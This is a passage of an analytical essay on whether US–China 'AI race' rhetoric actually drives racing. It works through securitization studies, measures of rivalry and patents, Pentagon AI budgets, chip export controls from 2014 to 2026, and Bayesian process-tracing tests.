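| Threat-based | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Defence against an outside danger | Exceptional measures, including secrecy |
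| Risk-based | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and resilience | Precautions and safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | Something people can measure and adjust | The most benefit, weighed against other goods | Trade-offs |

Only the threat-based kind resembles race rhetoric, and much official American language about AI is of the other kinds. The code "regulation" overlapped with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, had no security language in this sense.

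The contrast is sharpest between two official documents. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite as the interim report of 2019, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%. That report also refers to China 696 times.

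Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate shapes its language, so a security commission's document is about threats and a White House order is about rules. They also consider whether the difference comes from the president, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Comparing the commission's document with the order can't show which explanation is right, because the two differ in mandate, president and year, and ChatGPT was released between them.

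A document's subject also affects its score. The Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* scored 43.7% on "militarization", about four times the commission's score. The service writes neutral briefings for legislators, but a briefing on this subject has to discuss the military. A high density of military vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that somebody is making a securitizing move.

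Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose their texts for relevance and the speakers' authority, so their sample is purposive rather than random. It can show that both kinds of language exist in the United States and suggest explanations to test, but it can't show how common either kind is in American debate. Because it includes no Chinese texts, it also can't show whether American language is unusual. The article doesn't report whether a second person applying the 30 codes would have reached similar counts.

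The study cannot show the effects of rhetoric because it measures neither policy outcomes nor audience reactions. Its conclusion that threat-based language makes international agreement harder is based on theory and on earlier research on other dangers. To study effects, a researcher would need every statement from a defined setting, such as one committee's hearings over ten years, with dates that can be compared with those of later decisions.

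Counting references to China in congressional hearings would still be too crude. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes a company head who mentioned China to warn against copying its state-driven regulation. The study classifies this as "AI nationalism", but the speaker was comparing regulatory systems and did not say in that passage that America had to win anything.

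A count also needs a baseline. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the implied moral of 12,924 English-language news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles had far more morals of caution, but most of the difference arose because North American news is more negative in general. Politicians' speeches need the same correction. If a senator describes China as a menace in every speech, a measure of race rhetoric should count only how much more hostile the senator's tone is when the speech is about AI.

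Finally, a single document is a poor guide to a government's rhetoric. Judging by the 2023 order alone, the Biden White House hardly thought about AI in military terms. But its senior officials told Axios in January 2025 that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, as Transformer recounts, and Biden said in his farewell address that month that "America — not China — must lead the world" on AI. Party is also a poor guide to rhetoric. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on the need to beat China in the AI race and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell on wanting to "win against China", both at the same May 2025 hearing.

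### Rivalry without the AI talk

Political scientists have two established ways of deciding which states are rivals. William Thompson's list of strategic rivalries includes pairs of states whose leaders regarded each other as competitors, threats and enemies, which Thompson judged from histories of their foreign policies. This is close to what most people mean by rivalry, but the evidence for what leaders think is largely what they said and wrote, so using the list can bring back the circularity of measuring rivalry by rhetoric. The other is to count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The Correlates of War project's data on these disputes include explicit threats to use force, but a researcher can drop those and keep the incidents involving ships, aircraft and troops.

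Both methods suit patterns that last for decades. They can help establish that the United States and China were already rivals when talk of an AI race began. They are much less useful for judging whether the rivalry was worse in 2022 than in 2020, and version 5 of the dispute data ends in 2014.

The disputes over Taiwan are a better source for year-to-year changes. Taiwan's defence ministry has published regular counts of Chinese military aircraft near the island since September 2020, and those counts can rise without anyone mentioning AI. In August 2022, China held large exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited. The United States announced its big package of chip controls two months later. A study that left Taiwan out could easily attribute some of the tension caused by the exercises to rhetoric, although researchers would also have to check how long officials had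 been preparing the controls.

Military posture provides more measures like these, such as where each side bases its ships and how often American vessels pass through the Taiwan Strait. Total military budgets are less suitable because they include the AI spending that the study is trying to explain.

Trade disputes are plausibly connected to AI policy even when nobody is talking about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that as a trade war began in 2018, China's leaders saw AI as another field where state direction could help close the technological gap with the United States. Tariffs are also easy to date and count. In 2025, however, the Trump administration raised tariffs on American allies as well, so the useful figure is how much higher tariffs were on China than on other countries. Controls on AI chips should be excluded from any trade index because they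 are a form of racing.

These measures of rivalry will not always agree, and they cover different sides of the relationship, with flights near Taiwan tracking China's actions and American tariffs tracking Washington's. Averaging them into one index would hide the disagreement, so repeating the analysis with each measure is more informative. If the estimated effect of rhetoric is large with tariffs but disappears with flights, the result depends on the choice of rivalry measure, and readers should know that.

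### What counts as racing

Researchers often use national strategies to compare how governments race. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarise their 2025 study with Daniel Lambach, which covered 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. They found that all three waver between treating AI as a contest that one side must lose and as something from which everyone can gain. Security was one motive among several, alongside prosperity and status. The governments also left the meaning of AI open and described it more often as a key technology for the economy than as a weapon, though one Chinese document mentioned AI-enabled "killer bees". PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from the research group behind the study, adds that governments rarely use the opportunities they have to cooperate across borders.

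Schmid and her co-authors conclude that "arms race" is the wrong term and propose "geopolitical innovation race", meaning a competition for technological leadership among networks of firms, states and researchers who also cooperate. This describes the strategy papers fairly. But the study reconstructs how governments imagine the race, as Schmid and her co-authors acknowledge, so it is better evidence about rhetoric than about racing. The strategy papers they quote also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and well before the Action Plan.

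Patents at least result from what firms and laboratories do. Schmid and colleagues cite the World Intellectual Property Organization, which reported in 2019 that more than half of all existing AI patents dated from 2013 or later. That period begins four years before Americans started to worry about losing an AI race. Schmid and colleagues link the growth to cloud computing and better training data as well as China's rise.

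Which country leads in AI patents depends on the measure. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents from 2010 to 2023, ranked China first in volume and the United States first in citations, with Europe holding a limited share. VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* measured AI patents as a share of all patents and found the two countries about equal. The Brussels think tank Bruegel counted only breakthroughs in AI, chips and quantum computing. It found that the United States leads overall and that China is catching up, with particular strengths in AI for video and audio. European innovators take more than twice as long as American and Chinese ones to replicate breakthroughs from abroad.

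So a researcher could truthfully report that China is ahead, level or behind. Researchers also use different methods to decide what counts as an AI patent, which makes this worse, and VoxChina warns that classification errors can bias comparisons between countries.

A more basic objection to using patents here is that racing includes keeping work secret, whereas a patent is a published description of an invention. A company that keeps its training methods secret, or a military laboratory that classifies its work, will have fewer patents because it is racing harder. Patent counts also leave out data centres, chip purchases and export bans. And a firm that patents a better speech recogniser may only want to stop a local competitor from copying it.

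Spending is a more direct measure of racing. Transformer reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a large-scale state-led attempt to build AGI would need. These figures also have a commercial explanation, since Microsoft was competing with Google. A good measure of racing would separate government spending from company spending, and both from restrictions and secrecy, because rhetoric might affect one without affecting the others.

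### What the comparison between countries shows

With separate measures, researchers can compare how the United States and China, which share one rivalry, talk about AI. If the rivalry determined the rhetoric, their official language should be similar.

China isn't racing to build general AI, at least in its main plans. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that Chinese policy has been consistent since 2017, with the emphasis now broadening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy. It describes American federal policy as having shifted under Trump towards state influence over the whole AI industry, "primarily in the name of winning the geopolitical race with China". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, according to Transformer. The country's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March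 2026, mentions general AI only as a technology whose development paths China will "explore".

One can argue from this that something other than the rivalry must influence the rhetoric, such as elections or company lobbying. That would help researchers, who can estimate the effect of rhetoric only if some of it varies independently of rivalry. One can also argue that if race rhetoric causes racing, the country with less of it should race less. China's smaller private investment and its lack of a centralised computing programme would then support the critics of race rhetoric.

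The first objection is that the Chinese government controls what its officials and newspapers publish. An American plan has to win over legislators, companies and voters, and some of its writers will want applause, whereas a Chinese plan is largely an instruction to ministries and provinces. If Beijing wanted to overtake the United States without causing alarm there, it would publish roughly what it has published. Its plans are evidence of what it tells its officials to do about the economy, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders fear.

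The two states also hold different positions in the rivalry. The leader may talk about defending its lead, while the challenger gains little from announcing that it means to catch up. The same rivalry could therefore produce louder rhetoric from the leader than from the challenger, without any influence from lobbyists or elections. This objection seems stronger than the one about censorship, because it would apply even if every Chinese official spoke freely.

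Military programmes are hard to include in measures of racing. Outsiders can count Zhipu's funding rounds, but they have no such figures for what the Chinese armed forces spend on AI. China may therefore be racing harder than it appears to be, and the same is true to a lesser degree of the United States, because some of its work is classified.

A shortage of chips may also explain China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale, and that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. On this view, American export controls help explain both China's modest investment in the largest models and its talk of practical uses. That talk would then be a result of American racing rather than a cause of Chinese restraint. CERRE's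 finding that Chinese policy has been consistent since 2017 counts against this explanation, because the main chip controls came five years later. But China's growing emphasis on spreading AI through industry is recent, so the timing doesn't rule the explanation out.

Chinese leaders securitize AI too, which is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the simple contrast. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng traced this to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to concern for regime security, with great-power competition adding to both. The audience in this account is domestic, and Zeng thought the tactic could backfire by turning Chinese AI policy inward and harming the industry it was meant to help.

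Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, extends the argument to generative AI. ChatGPT's success made Beijing anxious about falling behind and about threats to its ideology, and it responded with rules to protect stability at home. The rules are meant to protect the political system, partly from what a chatbot might tell Chinese citizens. A researcher who measured only race rhetoric would score China low, while one who measured securitization in general might score it as high as the United States. Both could be right, because the claim that Chinese language is milder holds for talk of winning a race but not necessarily for security language as a whole.

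Translation makes this harder because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms appear near one another in policy texts from 2023 to 2025, rather than simply counting words. The term most closely associated with safety was "health" in EU texts, "robustness" in American texts and "stability" in Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words but regulate different things, and that this obstructs coordination more than rivalry does.

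The European result is based on plenty of text, but the American one is not. Guo and Zhang looked at words within a moving window of 15 words, and their counts show "robustness" in just 15 windows. A window that moves one word at a time passes over each word 15 times, so the term probably appears only once in their American collection. Their argument against rivalry is also too strong, because two governments can regulate chatbots for entirely different reasons and still compete for the same chips. The study does show that the results depend heavily on the choice of documents. The most central terms in its American texts included "risk", "privacy" and "education", with no sign of a race, because it drew on documents such as Biden's executive order. Choosing the Action Plan would give a different picture of American policy.

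Europe, which is not a party to the US–China rivalry, does not yet help separate the effects of rhetoric from those of rivalry. Both are mild there and there is little racing, as both sides of the dispute would predict. Schmid and colleagues found that EU documents put more weight on cooperation, regulation and liability than American ones, and Europe has few AI patents. But Europe is becoming less of an outsider. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, writes that the "rapid securitization of the AI sphere" may change the position of countries other than the two leaders. If European governments begin to talk about AI as a matter of survival while their relations with China stay the same, researchers would learn more from European spending in the following years than from another comparison between Washington and Beijing.

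For now, the comparison supports only the conclusion that the rivalry does not determine how a government talks about AI, since the United States and China talk about it differently. It cannot show whether that difference in rhetoric leads to a difference in racing, because the two countries also differ in chips, capital and political system.

### Warnings that failed

Good measures will not help if researchers apply them only to cases where rhetoric seems to have worked. Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, found that studies of securitization deal almost exclusively with successes. This bias began with the theory's founders, who wrote that they were mainly interested in successful cases because these show what security currently means. Ruzicka replies that researchers who choose cases by their outcome cannot support a causal claim, since the same cause may have been present in many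 cases where nothing happened.

Suppose officials issue 40 warnings about a foreign threat, and exceptional measures follow eight of them. In 40 otherwise similar situations without a warning, exceptional measures also follow eight times, so the warnings made no difference. But a researcher who studies only the eight warnings that were followed by measures will find a warning before every measure, and may wrongly conclude that security language is powerful.

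The literature is poorly equipped to correct this. *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (Baele and Jalea, 2023) reviewed 171 articles on securitization from 15 leading journals. Of the 82 with empirical content, 48 had an identifiable method, 13 explained it fully, and only three were quantitative. Ruzicka suspects that scholars may also be subject to a frequency illusion, overestimating how often they meet something memorable. In the psychology experiment that Ruzicka cites, people who read equal numbers of abstract and concrete words thought they had read more abstract ones. Someone trained to notice successful warnings may likewise overestimate how common they are. Ruzicka claims only that, without data on failures, nobody can tell whether this has happened.

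Ruzicka suggests several reasons why a securitizing move might fail. The speaker may not know which language works in that time and place. A warning about witchcraft, for example, would fail in Salem today. The speaker may also lack authority. Some dangers are hard to securitize, and Ruzicka's example is Barack Obama, who called for abolishing nuclear weapons and then oversaw a large upgrade of the American arsenal. Finally, the audience may refuse to believe the warning. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, many Liberians distrusted their government so much that they thought its warnings were lies.

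The warnings about China that Goddard and Krebs described made little headway for most of 25 years and are among the best examples of failure. A study that began in 2017 would include only the years when they were working. It would correctly show that warnings about China go with tougher policy, but it would miss the decades when similar warnings went with expanding trade. Goddard and Krebs add that eloquence and office don't explain the difference between success and failure either. Franklin Roosevelt, the more gifted orator, struggled to persuade a sceptical public that Germany was an imminent danger, while George W. Bush had little trouble framing the attacks of September 2001 as a war on American values. The American military has repeatedly called climate change a security problem without winning over politicians who normally defer to it.

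A list of failures in AI would include Altman's pitch to intelligence officials in 2017 and the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Other cases are hard to classify. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The state legislature passed the bill anyway, so the warning failed if legislators were its audience. If the audience was Governor Gavin Newsom, the website's backers got the veto they wanted, but he gave a different reason for it, objecting that the bill singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them.

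## Checking dates and documents on military spending and chip controls

A warning cannot have caused a decision that officials had already made. If an earlier warning changed their minds, what they wrote or said at the time should usually show some sign of it. Checking dates and documents can therefore be enough to reject many claims about the effects of race rhetoric, without any statistics. Military spending and chip controls suit these checks because governments publish and date their budgets and regulations.

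| Year | Rivalry | Rhetoric | Technical advances | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | China builds artificial islands in the South China Sea | Pentagon leaders warn about Chinese and Russian weapons, rarely about AI | Deep learning spreads after a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition | November: Pentagon announces the Third Offset strategy |
| 2015–16 | US warships sail past the islands; China rejects an international ruling on its claims | White House reports treat AI mainly as an economic and social matter | March 2016: AlphaGo beats a champion Go player | Early 2015: US blocks chip sales to four Chinese supercomputing centres |
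| 2017 | December: US strategy calls China a competitor | Americans call China's AI plan a "Sputnik moment" | June: Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind later language models | April: Project Maven. July: China's AI plan. October: Xi calls for faster military use of AI |
| 2018 | Tariff war begins | Mark Zuckerberg warns the Senate about Chinese competitors | First large language models | Pentagon opens an AI centre; Congress creates the National Security Commission on AI |
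| 2019–20 | Each government closes one of the other's consulates | Defence Secretary Esper and the commission warn about China | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | US restricts sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC |
| 2021 | Record numbers of Chinese military flights near Taiwan | March: the commission's final report | Models begin to write usable computer code | May: Pentagon asks for about $0.9 billion for AI |
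| 2022 | August: Chinese exercises around Taiwan | September: Biden's national security adviser calls for the largest possible lead | November: ChatGPT | October: broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools |
| 2023 | US shoots down a Chinese balloon | July: Alexandr Wang testifies that China is outspending the US on AI | March: GPT-4 | August: Replicator drone programme. October: tighter chip controls |
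| 2024 | More exercises around Taiwan | November: a congressional commission proposes a "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Models that reason at length before answering | December: further chip controls |
| 2025 | Tariffs pass 100%, then a truce | Wang's advertisement about "the AI War"; the Action Plan | January: DeepSeek R1 | April: US halts sales of H20 chips. July: US reverses the halt. December: Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 |
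| 2026 | Truce holds; Trump and Xi meet three times | US officials still call keeping the lead vital | US and Chinese models score almost level on a popular ranking | January: terms for H200 sales. April: Pentagon seeks $58.5 billion for AI and command systems. November: limits on remote use of US chips |

### What came before the race rhetoric

In November 2014 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset strategy, a plan to keep the American military ahead through new technology. The first two offsets, nuclear weapons and precision-guided weapons, made up for larger Soviet forces. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomous machines at the centre of the new strategy. A few months later the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying four Chinese supercomputing centres, saying it believed their machines were helping China's nuclear weapons work. In April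 2017 Work set up Project Maven, which used software to sort through drone video, at first from the campaign against Islamic State.

All three steps came before July 2017, when China published the AI plan to which Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race. Race rhetoric therefore did not start American military investment in AI or American restrictions on chips for China.

The early steps don't show that the rivalry caused everything that came later. The 2015 decision affected four buyers and the October 2022 rule affected a whole country, so rhetoric may have helped to enlarge a policy it did not start. The early steps are also poor evidence that rivalry with China was the only cause. Maven's first target was Islamic State. The Third Offset did respond to China and Russia, but Hagel and Work argued for it in speeches about a shrinking American lead, so it came before talk of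 an AI race but not before security rhetoric.

Dates can also mislead in the other direction. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The controls came out three weeks later, in a rule of more than 100 pages. Officials must have been writing the rule well before the speech, so the speech announced their reasoning and cannot have prompted the rule.

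China's 2017 AI plan is hard to classify as either rivalry or rhetoric, because it was a Chinese policy that also set off a wave of American rhetoric. Lis Siegel, an Oxford researcher interviewed on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, says that the trade war was already making the relationship more confrontational, but that nothing guaranteed AI would become the centre of it. Siegel thinks misreadings of the plan helped put it there. Chinese has no articles, so a phrase about becoming a leading AI power can come out in English as becoming *the* leading one. Some American readers also took a passage to be about AGI when it was more probably about general-purpose models. American alarm counts as an effect of the rivalry if it was a reaction to the plan itself, but if it was a reaction to a mistaken account of the plan, the rhetoric had a separate effect.

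### Military AI budgets

The Pentagon's budget requests show what the department wanted to buy, but it has changed what it counts as AI.

| Fiscal year | Date of request | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | March 2019 | $0.9 billion | AI |
| 2021 | February 2020 | $0.8 billion | AI |
| 2022 | May 2021 | $0.9 billion | AI |
| 2024 | March 2023 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | March 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
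| 2026 | June 2025 | $13.4 billion | Autonomy and autonomous systems |
| 2027 | April 2026 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control |

Transformer's figure for the growth in these requests starts in 2021, the lowest year in the table. Starting in 2020 would show requests doubling in four years rather than more than doubling in three. Spending was also growing before most of the race rhetoric. An older Congressional Research Service report put unclassified AI spending at just over $600 million in 2016.

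Wang's July 2023 testimony about Chinese spending, a popular example of influence, came four months too late to affect the Pentagon's 2024 request for $1.8 billion. The 2025 request was for the same amount. Earlier warnings from Wang or other executives may have had an effect. ChatGPT is not a good explanation for the 2024 request either, because it appeared at the end of November 2022, when the department would have settled most of the budget it published the following March.

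The figures for 2027 are much larger. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the $58.5 billion includes $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", and the request also supports the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 project. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a briefing published under the Pentagon's new name, lists $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Part of the thirtyfold rise from $1.8 billion in 2025 to $58.5 billion in 2027 is relabelling, since the later figure includes command networks.

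These are also requests, which Congress can refuse. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" as mandatory funding, which requires a law separate from the annual spending bills. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones and AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon sought this funding.

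The text of the main 2027 briefing mentions "strategic competition" but never names China. Other budget documents may name it, but the omission still fits poorly with the theory that warnings about China drive spending. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to spend nearly $55 billion on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaces Replicator. The Biden administration launched Replicator in 2023 expressly to counter China's advantage in numbers, and it cost about $500 million a year, roughly a hundredth of the planned spending on its successor.

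Relations with China had not suddenly worsened in early 2026 either, so a change in the rivalry doesn't explain the jump. A more likely explanation is that the wars in Ukraine and with Iran showed what cheap drones can do. The briefing calls them "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Trump had also decided in January that the total military budget should be $1.5 trillion, which left room for large new programmes.

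China publishes no military AI budget to compare with these figures, but its plans can be dated. The July 2017 plan covered defence as well as the economy. That October, Xi told the Communist Party congress to speed up military use of AI, and a 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated from public purchase records that the Chinese armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate leaves out classified purchases and is not directly comparable with the Pentagon's narrower figures.

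China's military plans may partly be a response to American ones. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in 2017 that Chinese strategists had followed the Third Offset closely. Americans then cited China's plans as a reason to spend more, as expected in a security dilemma.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

For example, process tracing can test the claim that the security commission's 2021 warning about China led the Biden administration to impose chip controls in October 2022 that it would not otherwise have imposed. A researcher might start out thinking this claim is as likely to be true as false, which is a prior probability of 0.5.

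In a hoop test, a researcher looks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if a claim is true. Failing the test makes the claim much less likely, but passing makes it only slightly more likely, because false claims often pass too. For example, if the commission persuaded the people who wrote the controls, some of them should have worked with it or used its report. Suppose a researcher would find such a link 95% of the time if the claim is true, and 50% of the time even if it is false, because Washington's technology experts mostly know one another.

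If the researcher looks and finds no link, the likelihood of that result is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Bayes' rule, which says how much evidence should change a probability, gives

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.09

Jason Matheny worked both at the commission and on the controls, which links the two. The claim therefore passes the test. This raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.66, while a failure would have lowered it much more.

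A smoking-gun test looks for something that may well be missing even if the claim is true, but that would hardly ever turn up if it were false. An example would be a 2022 memo in which an official who had opposed broad controls says that the commission's report changed their mind. Officials rarely write such things down, so the likelihood of finding one might be 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. Finding the memo would raise the probability to

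(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.91

| Result | Likelihood if the claim is true | Likelihood if it is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the hoop test | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Fails the hoop test | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun found | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Smoking gun not found | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The likelihoods are judgements, and the result is only as reliable as they are. If the official had hoped for a job with the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, flattery would be a plausible reason to write the memo. Raising the second likelihood from 0.02 to 0.1 to reflect that would lower the result from 0.91 to 0.67. If two people disagree about the result, they can at least find the source of their disagreement by writing down their numbers.

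Transformer's account of the controls cites no such memo. This is very weak evidence that none exists, because the relevant papers are mostly secret. The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes a 2022 exercise in the White House Situation Room, organised by Sullivan, on how an AI arms race with China might turn out. The details and results, which are classified, might show whether fear of losing a race changed anyone's mind about chips or whether the participants had already decided.

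The public documents give mixed evidence. Sullivan gave the September 2022 speech at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. This is another link of the kind used in a hoop test. But the commission had asked the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. Something besides the published recommendation must have persuaded the White House to go further.

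Concern about AI itself may have motivated the chip controls. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, people who worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general came to focus on China, as a state that might misuse it or reach AGI first. If so, the fear of AI came before the talk of a race with China, and both may have contributed to the controls.

### When every document cites China

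Researchers often treat a reference to China in a budget request or regulation as evidence that fear of China produced the document. The strength of that evidence depends on how often officials would have mentioned China anyway. Suppose that when officials make a request because of warnings about China, they cite China 95% of the time. The table shows how finding such a reference changes the probability that warnings led to the request, starting from 0.5.

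| Share of requests made for other reasons that also cite China | Probability of the claim after finding a reference |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the document has no value as evidence. Pentagon budgets under Biden came close to this case, because the department called China its "pacing challenge" and used the phrase to justify ships, missiles and software alike. Chip controls are a more extreme case, because a rule that restricts exports to China has to name China, whatever the motive behind it.

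Ten budget requests that copy one sentence from the national defence strategy are one piece of evidence, so collecting more like them doesn't help. A researcher would learn more from drafts. If officials wrote a case for better logistics software and added China in the last revision, the reference was probably discourse mirroring, which means restating an existing proposal in the prevailing language of threat. If the first draft began with a Chinese weapon and the amount of money changed with the intelligence about that weapon, the threat probably influenced the request.

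### Who promoted the race narrative, and for what

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a preprint by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, traces how technology companies used the narrative of a race with China to promote policies ranging from export controls to lighter regulation. Transformer's article, by one of the four, sets out much of the evidence. The table lists some of its examples and what happened afterwards.

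| Promoter | Argument | Policy wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2017 | China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in public money for OpenAI | An official reportedly judged it a sales pitch; Microsoft later put up billions |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | With limits on facial recognition, the US would fall behind Chinese firms | Lighter regulation | Congress passed no such limits |
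| Security commission, 2021 | The US is unprepared for Chinese progress | Fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending; tighter controls on chipmaking tools | Requests roughly doubled by 2024; controls came in 2022 |
| Dario Amodei, from 2024 | China could overtake the US militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls | Biden tightened them, Trump loosened them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chinese authoritarian AI could prevail | Data centres, government use of AI, looser copyright rules | The Action Plan covers the first two but not copyright |
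| Nvidia, 2025 | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls | The US approved large sales to China |

OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, even the one on copyright. This is convincing evidence that OpenAI uses the rivalry with China to promote its policies, because it is hard to believe that such different proposals all follow from a sober reading of Chinese intentions.

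The evidence of influence is much weaker. As the last column shows, proposals backed by the same kind of argument succeeded, failed or partly succeeded. The commission's report is the most useful case because it used one warning about China to support two big recommendations, one on chip controls and one on military AI spending. The government adopted wide controls within two years, but its requests for military AI money fell far short of a fivefold rise by 2025. If the warning had been enough by itself, both recommendations should have succeeded. It may have been necessary for the controls, but they also cost the Treasury little and had advocates inside the White House.

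Altman's 2017 claim is not evidence of influence either. OpenAI was using the narrative very early, but the official it tried to persuade did not accept it, and OpenAI raised its money elsewhere. Still, others who heard the claim may have reacted differently, and the failed request for money may have left somebody more worried about China.

The origin of the commission itself is better evidence of influence. According to Siegel, Schmidt was already promoting software and AI for the military on a Pentagon advisory board before he began warning forcefully about China in late 2017. He then suggested a national commission, Defence Secretary Jim Mattis wrote a letter supporting it, and Congress created it with Schmidt as chairman. This order suggests that Schmidt already wanted more military AI, then found that China was a better argument for it, and that the argument helped create the commission.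 But Schmidt was also a former head of Google who already advised the Pentagon, so Mattis might have backed his proposal for an AI commission even if Schmidt had given a different reason for it.

Much of Transformer's case concerns people and money. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET, the research organisation RAND, and fellowships that placed AI specialists in government. Two other officials whom Wired linked to the controls, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, ended up in technology roles at the White House, and Chhabra later became head of national security policy at Anthropic, as ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* notes. Under Trump, people with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel took senior posts. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.)

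These connections show that the promoters had access but, as with Matheny, the appointments may have mattered more than any warning about China. Transformer says only that these groups "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking. It also lists model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, among the items restricted in October 2022, but the government first restricted them in January 2025. Researchers should therefore check the dates in such accounts against the rules.

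### Restricting chips and selling them for the same reason

The rhetoric of beating China stayed much the same from Biden to Trump, while chip policy changed direction. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that race rhetoric determined chip policy. *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (Axios, September 2025) found that leaders in government and business agreed that America had to win but were deeply split over selling advanced chips to China.

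Comparing Biden with Trump has a weakness because the two presidents differ in many ways, but the same reversal also happened within a few months under Trump alone. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. According to the Cairo Review, supporters of the ban saw the H20 as the last chokepoint in hardware because it runs trained models, which takes a lot of computing in newer AI systems. In July the administration let sales resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, although the president, the rivalry and the slogan had not changed.

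In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the terms the Commerce Department set in January, under which the US government takes a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster.

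The chip sales that the US government has approved contrast sharply with Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the government had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

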